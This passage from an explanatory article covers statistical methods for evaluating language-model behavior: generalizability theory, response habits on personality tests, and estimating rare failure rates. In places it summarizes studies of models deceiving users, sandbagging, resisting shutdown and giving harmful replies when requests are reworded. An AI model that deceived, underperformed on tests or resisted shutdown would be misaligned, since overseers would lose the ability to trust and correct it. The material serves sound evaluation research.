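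- σ²(p) is the variance between the systems' general levels, which the testers want to measure.
- σ²(s) comes from situations that raise or lower the behavior in every system alike.
- σ²(ps) comes from particular systems reacting differently to particular situations, as in an if-then signature.
- σ²(e) is the variation between runs of one system in one situation, along with anything unexplained.

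A 1969 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates σ²(s). Participants heard a crash in the next room and a woman crying out in pain. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Even with such a large change in the overall level, the most helpful people could still be the most helpful in both conditions. The camp study concerned σ²(ps), because the children's ranking changed from one situation to another.

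The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences in general level:

coefficient = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(ps)/S + σ²(e)/(S × R)]

S is the number of situations and R is the number of runs in each. Adding runs shrinks only the last term, while adding situations shrinks the last two. The formula omits σ²(s) because a situation that affects every system equally does not change their ranking. It does affect the estimate of a rate, so a second measure, the *dependability coefficient*, adds σ²(s)/S inside the brackets.

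For an invented example, let σ²(p) be 0.20, σ²(ps) 0.30 and σ²(e) 0.50. Single acts in different situations then correlate at 0.20, as in Hartshorne and May's tests. Testers who can afford 25 runs of each system could arrange them in several ways:

| Arrangement of 25 runs | Correlation if testers repeat the same situations | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 situation, 25 runs | 0.96 | 0.38 |
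| 5 situations, 5 runs each | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 25 situations, 1 run each | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The 0.86 from the Spearman-Brown formula reappears in the last row because the formula assumed that each act came from a different situation. Testers who ran one situation 25 times would get almost the same ranking whenever they repeated the test, and could easily mistake that consistency for evidence about the systems in general. Even unlimited runs of that situation would raise the coefficient to only 0.40. The middle column applies if the tested situations are the only ones that matter, for example when a company will use a model for a single fixed task.

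Graders also add variance, because some are harsher on one system than on another. If several graders score every transcript, this variance shrinks only as the number of graders grows. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates a similar case in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English. Each model uses four wordings of the instructions and grades every request five times with each wording. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree at about 0.93, but the coefficient for a single grading is only 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable. Grading each request five times with the same model and wording raises it to 0.78, while four gradings spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88.

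Because Kishore chose the variances, these figures show how the method works, not how much real graders disagree. Kishore also gave all three models a shared bias toward longer answers. The coefficient did not detect this bias and counted part of it as real differences in quality. Only a comparison with human ratings revealed it. Mitchell (1979), in *Interobserver Agreement, Reliability, and Generalizability of Data Collected in Observational Studies*, similarly concluded that agreement between human observers is desirable but doesn't by itself make the data good.

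### What changes when the subject is an AI model

Testers can start every run of a language model from the same context, with no record of the other runs, whereas a child put back into the same situation remembers the earlier occasions. The model's runs are therefore independent, as the Spearman-Brown formula requires, and testers can measure a prompt's elicitation probability directly. Mischel and Shoda had to estimate each child's tendencies from encounters scattered over a summer. Because runs are so easy to repeat, σ²(e) is the easiest source of error to reduce. Testers may therefore add runs when they need more situations, which take more work because someone has to write or collect them. Replies within a single conversation are not independent, since each one becomes part of the context for the next.

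Another difference is that a company can run the same model in a million conversations at once. Human employees have different signatures, so a request that provokes one of them may not provoke most of the others. Because copies of a model share one signature, a request that reliably makes the model behave badly will do so for everyone who sends it, and running more copies won't average out the bad behavior.

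Like the validity correlations in thin-slice research, these coefficients describe differences within a group. If ten chatbots all flatter users at almost the same rate, σ²(p) is close to zero and so is the generalizability coefficient, even if the testers measured every rate precisely. Groups of models are also small, and their members often have similar training data. Variances estimated from a few cases can be too imprecise to be useful. In Kishore's example, the estimated variance between three models' average grades is 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

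A model whose internal settings stay fixed is steadier in one way than any child at the camp, because the same context will produce the same probabilities a year later. But providers sometimes update a model without notice, and transcripts from before the update are then evidence about a different system. Kishore recommends recording the exact version and date of each test.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the tested situations are a random sample of those that matter. Testers usually write their own, and may group them in ways that have little to do with what changes the model's behavior. Mischel and Shoda faced this problem too. Earlier researchers had sorted situations by place or activity, such as the dining hall or woodworking, and a child's behavior in woodworking did little to predict their behavior elsewhere. So before the main study, the camp researchers asked children and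 staff to describe particular children, and noted the conditions they attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". They used those conditions to choose the five situations. They warned that no stable pattern will appear if researchers sort situations by features that mean nothing to the people they study. Testers who use headings that make sense to people, such as "coding" and "grief", would likewise have to check whether a model's behavior actually changes between them or depends on something else, such as whether the user has already stated an opinion.

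## Whether language models have stable traits

Averaging many answers produces a reliable score, but that score is useful only if it reflects the trait the test is meant to measure. Language models can get very reliable scores on personality tests for a reason other than that trait.

A *trait* is a tendency that reappears when testers change the questions, the framing or the task. A *response habit*, which psychologists call response bias, is a tendency to choose, say, high numbers or option B whatever the question. Suppose a model answers 4, on a scale from 1 to 5, to every statement in a test of anxiety. Its score will be the same every time but won't measure anxiety. Every model has dispositions, in the sense that each possible response has some probability in each context. Whether the model has traits depends on whether a few scores can summarize those probabilities.

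### Statements worded in both directions

Psychologists guard against response habits by wording some statements in the opposite direction. An anxious person will tend to agree with "I worry about things", a *forward* item, and disagree with "I keep my cool", a *reverse* item. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such items to find out why models' scores differ. They describe each answer with an equation:

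answer = m + k × (θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items. The response habit b pushes every answer in the same direction, and ε is random noise. Over many items the noise averages out, leaving an average of θ + b on the forward items and 2m − θ + b on the reverse items. On a scale from 1 to 5, two respondents might look like this:

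| | Trait (θ) | Habit (b) | Forward average | Reverse average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious respondent | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Respondent who picks high numbers | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

A test with only forward items would give them the same score. Averaging over more forward items, Epstein's remedy for noisy single acts, would only give a more precise estimate of θ + b, the trait plus the habit. If the test has both forward and reverse items, half the difference between the two averages gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus the midpoint, gives the habit.

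The same idea works for a whole group. If traits and habits are independent, the covariance between forward and reverse averages equals the variance of the habit b minus the variance of the trait θ. The correlation is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in their traits and positive when they differ mainly in their habits. If the correlation is ρ, habits account for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents.

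### Results for 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item questionnaire on the five main personality traits, starting a new context for each item. They compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. The correlations between forward and reverse averages had opposite signs:

| Trait | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 |
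| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 |

Response habits accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for all 300 statements, but the correlations were still between 0.55 and 0.74 without those models.

Like generalizability coefficients, these percentages would not reveal a trait that all models share. But if developers had trained all 56 models to be very agreeable, the models should have scored well above the midpoint on agreeableness once the researchers separated out the habit. Instead, their scores clustered near the midpoint on every trait.

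More capable models had weaker habits. Size made little difference among the 46 open models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had weaker habits than the open ones. Their habits were about as strong as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as strong on openness and extraversion. Since most of the 56 models were fairly small open ones, the 81–90% figure probably overstates the problem for the strongest systems. Even among the proprietary models, the correlations were weakly positive, whereas in people they were negative.

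The researchers then looked at 29 scales and tasks, most of them about risk-taking. A scale is usually considered good if answers to its items correlate with one another. For the models, this agreement depended almost entirely on how many items were reverse-scored. The correlation between the share of reverse-scored items and the average agreement among items was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Scales with few or no reverse-scored items looked excellent by this measure, but agreement was about zero on balanced scales.

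This was also true of tasks in which models chose between gambles. If the risky gamble moves from option B to option A, a model that prefers risky gambles should switch its answer to A, but a model that tends to pick B regardless of content will not. Asking for choices instead of self-descriptions therefore doesn't solve the problem if the choices always come in the same format.

Nobody knows what causes these habits. Some models tend to pick high numbers and others low ones, so a general bias toward agreeing cannot explain them. The tests may also be partly responsible, because statements such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a chatbot. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether better tests would find stable traits.

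### Self-descriptions and behavior

Even with response habits removed, a model's self-description might not predict its behavior. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested them on several adapted psychological tasks. In one task, a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining from good cards and losing from bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, and the researchers checked whether it changed its answer after seeing the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

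About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance, so the models' self-descriptions were not completely unrelated to their behavior. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction expected from research on people, and chance alone would give 50%. A tester could not have used human psychology to predict whether a model that called itself agreeable would be more or less sycophantic. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B, the only model clearly above chance, had 82% of its links in the human direction.

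When Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable, the models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A developer who checked the instruction with a questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that it changed the model's behavior.

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared stated and enacted altruism in 24 models. The models rated 15 statements about their own altruism on a scale from 1 to 7 and chose between two options in 17 dilemmas, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it or donate it. Their self-ratings averaged 5.65, which converts to 77.5%, and they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. Andric concludes that models overestimate their altruism, but the two percentages are in different units, since the self-rating is not a forecast of how often a model will choose altruistically.

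The correlation across models, which avoids this problem, was 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.66), so the self-ratings could be useless or fairly informative. The dilemmas also involved advising a friend, which requires no sacrifice from the adviser.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a set of tests that matches statements to behavior more closely. The researchers first reworded questionnaire items as statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people do so. They then turned 155 such statements into 2,262 *situational judgment tests*, short dilemmas in which one action fits the statement and another goes against it. Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words, and another model identified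 the action recommended in each answer.

To test whether self-descriptions predicted this advice, the researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a model may give a clearly right answer regardless of its general tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to rank the models correctly. The statements a given model agreed with most were often not the ones its advice followed most closely.

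Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a typical model recommended the same action in more than 90% of its 20 answers. Answers from ten different models agreed at least 83% of the time. This similarity makes the models hard to rank, which could hide a relation between their self-ratings and their advice.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how often they would do things such as give in to pushback. Across nine evaluations, the correlation between these forecasts and the models' actual behavior was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models' forecasts therefore seem to reflect general knowledge about AI assistants rather than knowledge of their own behavior.

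Self-descriptions can still reflect a large change in a single model. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that became broadly harmful after one round of further training and improved after another. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first round and less harmful after the second, in line with separate measurements of their behavior. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia and weaker in those trained on code. Asking a model about itself may therefore help developers notice that training has gone badly wrong, even if the answers cannot show which of two ordinary models is safer.

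### Personality scores in different settings

A score can also be stable in one setting and change in another. In *PTCBench* (2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues told models they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had gone through one of six life events, such as a divorce. They then gave the models a personality questionnaire and collected 39,240 trait scores from four models and two agent frameworks.

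Without a setting, repeated tests gave nearly the same scores. After a prompt about divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3, on scales with a maximum of 60. The paper reports changes on more than one scale, so their direction is more certain than their size. The software around the model also affected its scores. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points across the different places, but it fell by nearly 20 in several of them when the model ran inside AutoGen, an agent framework.

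These results are weaker evidence against stable traits than they may seem. A prompt about having just been through a divorce invites the model to play a part, and a model that plays it well should give different answers. The experiment shows that getting the same score five times in a neutral setting is poor evidence of a trait, but it doesn't show that a model would treat users differently if they mentioned their own divorce.

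### One factor behind 37 behaviors

The strongest evidence for something like a trait comes from tests of behavior. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and resistance to shutdown. Many scenarios had several turns, and a simulated user pushed harder if the model began to give way. In one, the user claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it stands by its criticism of a flawed business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each transcript from 1 (the model showed exactly the failure being tested) to 5 (the model handled the situation perfectly).

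Models that did well on one behavior usually did well on others. Of the correlations between pairs of behaviors, 95.3% were positive, and their average was 0.54. Petrova and Burden then looked for a *factor*, a single score for each model that accounts for as much of the variation in all 37 behaviors as possible. They rescaled each behavior to have a variance of 1, so the total variance was 37. The first factor accounted for 22.28 of this, or 60.2%, and the second for only 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first factor would exceed 5.34 only 5% of the time.

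If this factor is real, testers could measure a few behaviors and use them to predict others, including some that nobody has tested. How well this works depends on each behavior's *loading*, its correlation with the factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the differences between models that the factor accounts for:

| Behavior | Loading | Share of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.963 | 93% |
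| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 0.232 | 5% |
| Self-preservation | −0.113 | 1% |

The low figure for sandbagging may only mean that the test was easy, since nearly every model scored close to 5. Self-preservation is more troubling because it was the only behavior with a negative loading (−0.113). Since 5 is always the best score, a negative loading should mean that models that were better overall did slightly worse on self-preservation, although the paper's text describes the opposite relation. With only 24 models, the loading is too close to zero to establish either. A good general score is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a model will resist being shut down, so testers still have to measure that separately.

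The factor may also partly measure capability. Its correlation with an index of general ability was 0.72 among the 19 models with both scores, so the two share about 52% of their variance. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.88, or 16% to 78% of the variance. A more capable model might score higher because it is better at recognizing what a scenario calls for, even if it is no more likely to act well when nobody is checking.

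The study tested fewer models than behaviors, and the 24 models came from only nine companies. A company that invests heavily in safety training probably works on many of these behaviors at once. The factor might mostly reflect differences between companies' training programs, and it might not hold if a company trained hard against deception but neglected sycophancy. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that shared training could explain the pattern.

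Using a single grader could also strengthen the factor. A model's style might lead Claude Opus 4.5, the grader, to score it higher on all 37 behaviors, much as a habit of choosing high numbers raises every forward item. The grader's scores correlated at 0.84 with people's scores on 50 scenarios, so style is unlikely to explain most of the result. But the grader and the human raters often disagreed about which failures had occurred, even when they gave similar scores.

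Petrova and Burden left to future work the task of comparing the factor with real-world outcomes, such as incident reports and user complaints. The factor is evidence that one set of test results predicts another from the same benchmark, but nobody has shown that it predicts which models cause fewer problems in use.

### Other evidence of lasting differences

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models three very different tasks: steering a drone, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and investing money. Each model first assessed the risk and then chose an action, so the researchers could tell whether a risky choice came from failing to detect the danger or from accepting a risk the model had identified.

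Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Even allowing for the choice of which model to leave out, the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 2,000. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' order was less consistent across tasks when they were ranked by how strongly they reacted to increasing risk.

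Response habits might explain some of this agreement. Sun and colleagues coded decisions in all three tasks from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). If the models saw the options in that order, a habit of choosing low or high numbers would look like a consistent attitude to risk. Reversing the order in some trials would distinguish the two.

*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) found lasting differences between models after removing response habits. Ten open models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how exciting or how moral each word is. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from particular models rating particular words differently, separate from noise and any general preference for high or low numbers. This corresponds to σ²(ps) in generalizability theory, the part of the variance that contains if-then signatures. A model's unusual ratings on one quality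 were also better than other models' ratings at predicting its unusual ratings on the other qualities. Nobody has tested whether these patterns predict how a model treats users.

Refusals of harmful requests may also have a common source. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dominant factor across different kinds of harmful request, more than seven times as large as the next. This makes it more plausible that a model that refuses one kind of harmful request will refuse others, but testers also care about behaviors other than refusal.

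### How both results can hold

Meyer and colleagues found that models' scores reflected almost no differences in traits, while Petrova and Burden found that one factor explained most of theirs. The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. A model can get a personality score on a questionnaire by picking 4 for every statement, regardless of what the statements mean. It can't handle a conversation with a manipulative user that way, because the grader judges what it wrote. Developers also train models extensively on how to respond to users and probably much less on how to fill in questionnaires, so there is little reason to expect a model's questionnaire answers to match its behavior in conversation.

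The other reason is that a factor can rank models perfectly without describing how any one of them behaves across situations. Suppose three models fail at these rates:

| | Under pressure to deceive | Asked for private data | Told to shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Model B | 20% | 40% | 2% |
| Model C | 40% | 80% | 4% |

Every correlation between columns is 1.0, so a single factor would account for all of the variation. Yet model A fails twenty times as often with private data as with shutdown. Someone who knew only that A was the best of the three could expect it to be the best in a fourth situation too, but could not predict whether it would fail 1% or 20% of the time. The factor analysis cannot show the failure rate because rescaling first removes each behavior's average.

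Real models' scores were uneven too. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which ranked first overall, averaged 4.88 on safety but 4.03 on robustness to adversarial users. Mistral Large 3, which ranked last, averaged 3.84 on accepting human oversight but only 2.39 on avoiding manipulation, so a tester who saw only the oversight scenarios would have judged it much too favorably.

Preferences can likewise keep their broad order while the details change. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, some made with no task and others made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' broad ranking of different kinds of outcome mostly stayed the same, but rankings within each kind changed substantially. The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region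 for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate measured while a model writes school essays may therefore not apply when it writes news articles.

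## How many transcripts it takes to estimate a rate

Even if testers sample the right situations, they see only some of the prompts users will send and only some of the outputs each prompt can produce, so their estimates vary from sample to sample. This variation is called *sampling variance*. A few hundred transcripts usually make it small enough for common behaviors, but rare behaviors would require more transcripts than testers can practically collect, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from smaller samples.

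### The error in a simple rate

Suppose testers draw n transcripts independently and find the behavior in a share p̂ of them. The *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true rate, is:

standard error = √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n)

In a large sample, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true rate about 95% of the time. If 14 of 300 replies are flattering, the estimate is 4.7%, the standard error is 1.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 2.3% to 7.1%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transcripts, so testers need four times as many transcripts to halve it.

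For a rare behavior, what matters is mostly the size of the error relative to the rate. When p̂ is small, the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√c, where c is the number of cases found. Testers who want a standard error of 10% of the rate therefore need about 100 cases, which takes about a million transcripts if the behavior occurs once in 10,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for a model that fails once in 100,000 attempts and arrives at ten million samples.

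### When no failures appear

If testers find no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if they were certain that the behavior never happens. It is better to calculate the highest true rate that could still plausibly produce a clean sample. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3.

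| Transcripts, all clean | Highest plausible rate | Cases in a million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

If 300 transcripts contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million conversations. It could also be far lower, or zero.

The usual formula is still common, and Miller (2024) recommended it to people who test language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many tests are too small for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. However, they drew the true rates evenly from 0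 to 100%, so few were very low, and the formula can do much worse when the rate is low. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 74% of samples of 300 will contain no cases, and each of those samples will produce an interval from 0 to 0, which misses the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives for small samples. One is the *Wilson interval*, which contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of the estimate. For 14 cases in 300, it runs from 2.8% to 7.7%. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After 300 clean transcripts, it gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.99%, nearly the same limit as the rule of three.

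The bootstrap, which resamples the data, doesn't solve the problem because every resample of a clean sample is also clean. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals for small sets of yes-or-no results contained the true rate only about 83% of the time, compared with 95% for Wilson intervals.

### New prompts and repeated outputs

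Testers can enlarge a sample by writing new prompts or by running the old ones again. Miller's formula shows what each achieves. With n independent prompts and K outputs from each:

variance of the estimated rate = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variance in elicitation probability between prompts. W is the variance within prompts, which is p(1 − p) for a prompt with elicitation probability p, averaged over all prompts. The standard error is the square root of the result. As in generalizability theory, extra repeats shrink only the last term, W/K.

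In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one output per prompt, two outputs cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds.

Rarer behaviors can follow the same pattern. Suppose a chatbot flatters half the time on 10% of prompts and never on the rest, for an overall rate of 5%. Then B is 0.0225 and W is 0.025. Testers who start with 300 prompts could spend a larger budget in two ways:

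| Total outputs | Standard error if they repeat the same 300 prompts | Standard error if every prompt is new |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.26 points | 1.26 points |
| 600 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| 3,000 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 30,000 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The first column barely changes after about five repeats. If every prompt had the same 5% chance of producing flattery, B would be zero and repeats would be as informative as new prompts. If each prompt always or never produced flattery, repeats would add no information.

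*New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, describes two tests on which a group of models scored about 83% on average. One asked about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent on the table test when they answered the same question repeatedly, but their success also varied more from one question to another. Repeating questions would therefore be more useful on the logic test, while adding new questions would be more useful on the table test.

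*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the same agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed set, B drops out because testers have already included every prompt they care about. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when there is too little evidence that they differ on similar questions. Testers who want to predict behavior in use almost always need the accuracy on the wider population, which has a larger error.

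Some testers try to remove W by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next piece of text. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the model will also run at that setting in use. In a true-or-false test at temperature zero, a 60% chance of one answer becomes 100%, and a 40% chance becomes zero. The variation within prompts disappears, but the variation between them can triple, and the average can change too. A behavior that a prompt produces one time in a thousand will usually not appear in the test at all.

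Testers comparing two models can reduce the error without collecting more transcripts by giving both models the same prompts and averaging the differences in their scores. Prompts that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller recommends this method wherever it is practical. If the two models' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5, it halves the variance of the comparison.

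### Why related prompts count for less

Testers often write one scenario and vary its details, which gives them many prompts but fewer independent ones. If prompts come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. For 300 prompts built from 30 scenarios, with ten versions each and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5, so the 300 prompts estimate the rate about as precisely as 55 independent ones would.

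Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading comprehension test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions gave about as much precision as a thousand independent ones. On another reading test the error grew by only 10%, so testers can't use the same adjustment for every test.

The rule of three also assumes that results are independent. If the 300 clean transcripts came from 30 scenarios, and a model's behavior depends entirely on the scenario, the testers have only 30 independent results. The highest plausible rate is then nearly 10%, not 1%.

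### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

A prompt that produces harmful output once in 10,000 tries and one that never does will both look safe in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues wanted to use the difference between them to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts, and measure each one's elicitation probability p.
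2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and note what share S of the test prompts scored at least as high as each. For the highest score this is 1/m, for the second 2/m, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) to get the forecast for the riskiest of the n prompts.

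Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the tenth riskiest has one of 10⁻⁶. If the line passes through both points, the exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. The forecast is then 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18%, for the riskiest of 100,000. The forecast can be this high even though the model probably never misbehaved in the test.

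The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics concerning the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this shape, but whether a particular set of prompts follows it has to be tested.

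They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts of *worst-query risk* (the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt) were also within a factor of ten.

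The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were under one power of ten, the others must have averaged at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these large errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

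For comparison, the researchers also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, which amounts to assuming that −log p follows a *log-normal* distribution. Ordinary prompts largely determine the shape of that curve, but the risk comes from unusual ones. This method's average error was 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated worst-query risk 72% of the time (coincidentally the same percentage as above), compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are usually the worse mistake for safety decisions.

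The gap was wider when the researchers forecast what share of prompts would have an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. The Gumbel method was typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. The log-normal method's error grew with more data, from a factor of 2,000 with 100 test prompts to 11,000 with 1,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. They also varied a developer's standing instructions to the model and forecast how likely it would be to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions.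 The average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the log-normal method. Forecasts are most useful for questions where no instructions in the test had pushed the bad answer above 50%, and on those the errors were 14 points and 18 for the log-normal method.

The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied the number of prompts but not the kind. A forecast from last month's prompts can fail if users start asking about new subjects, or if attackers learn which wordings work. The forecast also depends on just ten prompts, so a different test set of the same size can give a noticeably different result.

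### Sampling rare behavior more efficiently

Measuring the probability of a rare behavior by repeated sampling alone takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the number needed with *importance sampling*. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful replies more often, then weighted each reply to correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as one hundredth of a case.

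This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. The comparison is less exact for the rarest cases, because the brute-force figures came from 10,000 outputs per prompt, which would contain about one harmful reply at that rate. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of a commercial model usually lack.

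Angell and colleagues also gave five fairly small open models the same 313 harmful requests, first taking one output at a temperature of zero and then sampling 10,000:

| Model | Harmful reply in the single output | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
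| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Phi-4 looked nearly as risky as Llama-3.1-8B in the first test and much safer in the second.

Rewording a request also changed the estimated risk. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, with no attempt to trick the target. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor predictor for another. When the researchers combined estimates for many wordings, they could predict the highest risks among prompts they had held back. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request could appear both in the prompts used for the prediction and in those held back. This makes prediction easier than it would be for new subjects.

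Some failures are easier to find because they cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school math problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The researchers' program used early failures to choose which values to try more often, then gave the results for those values less weight when estimating the overall rate. This cut the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. But the program needs some failures to start from, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that had too few failures.

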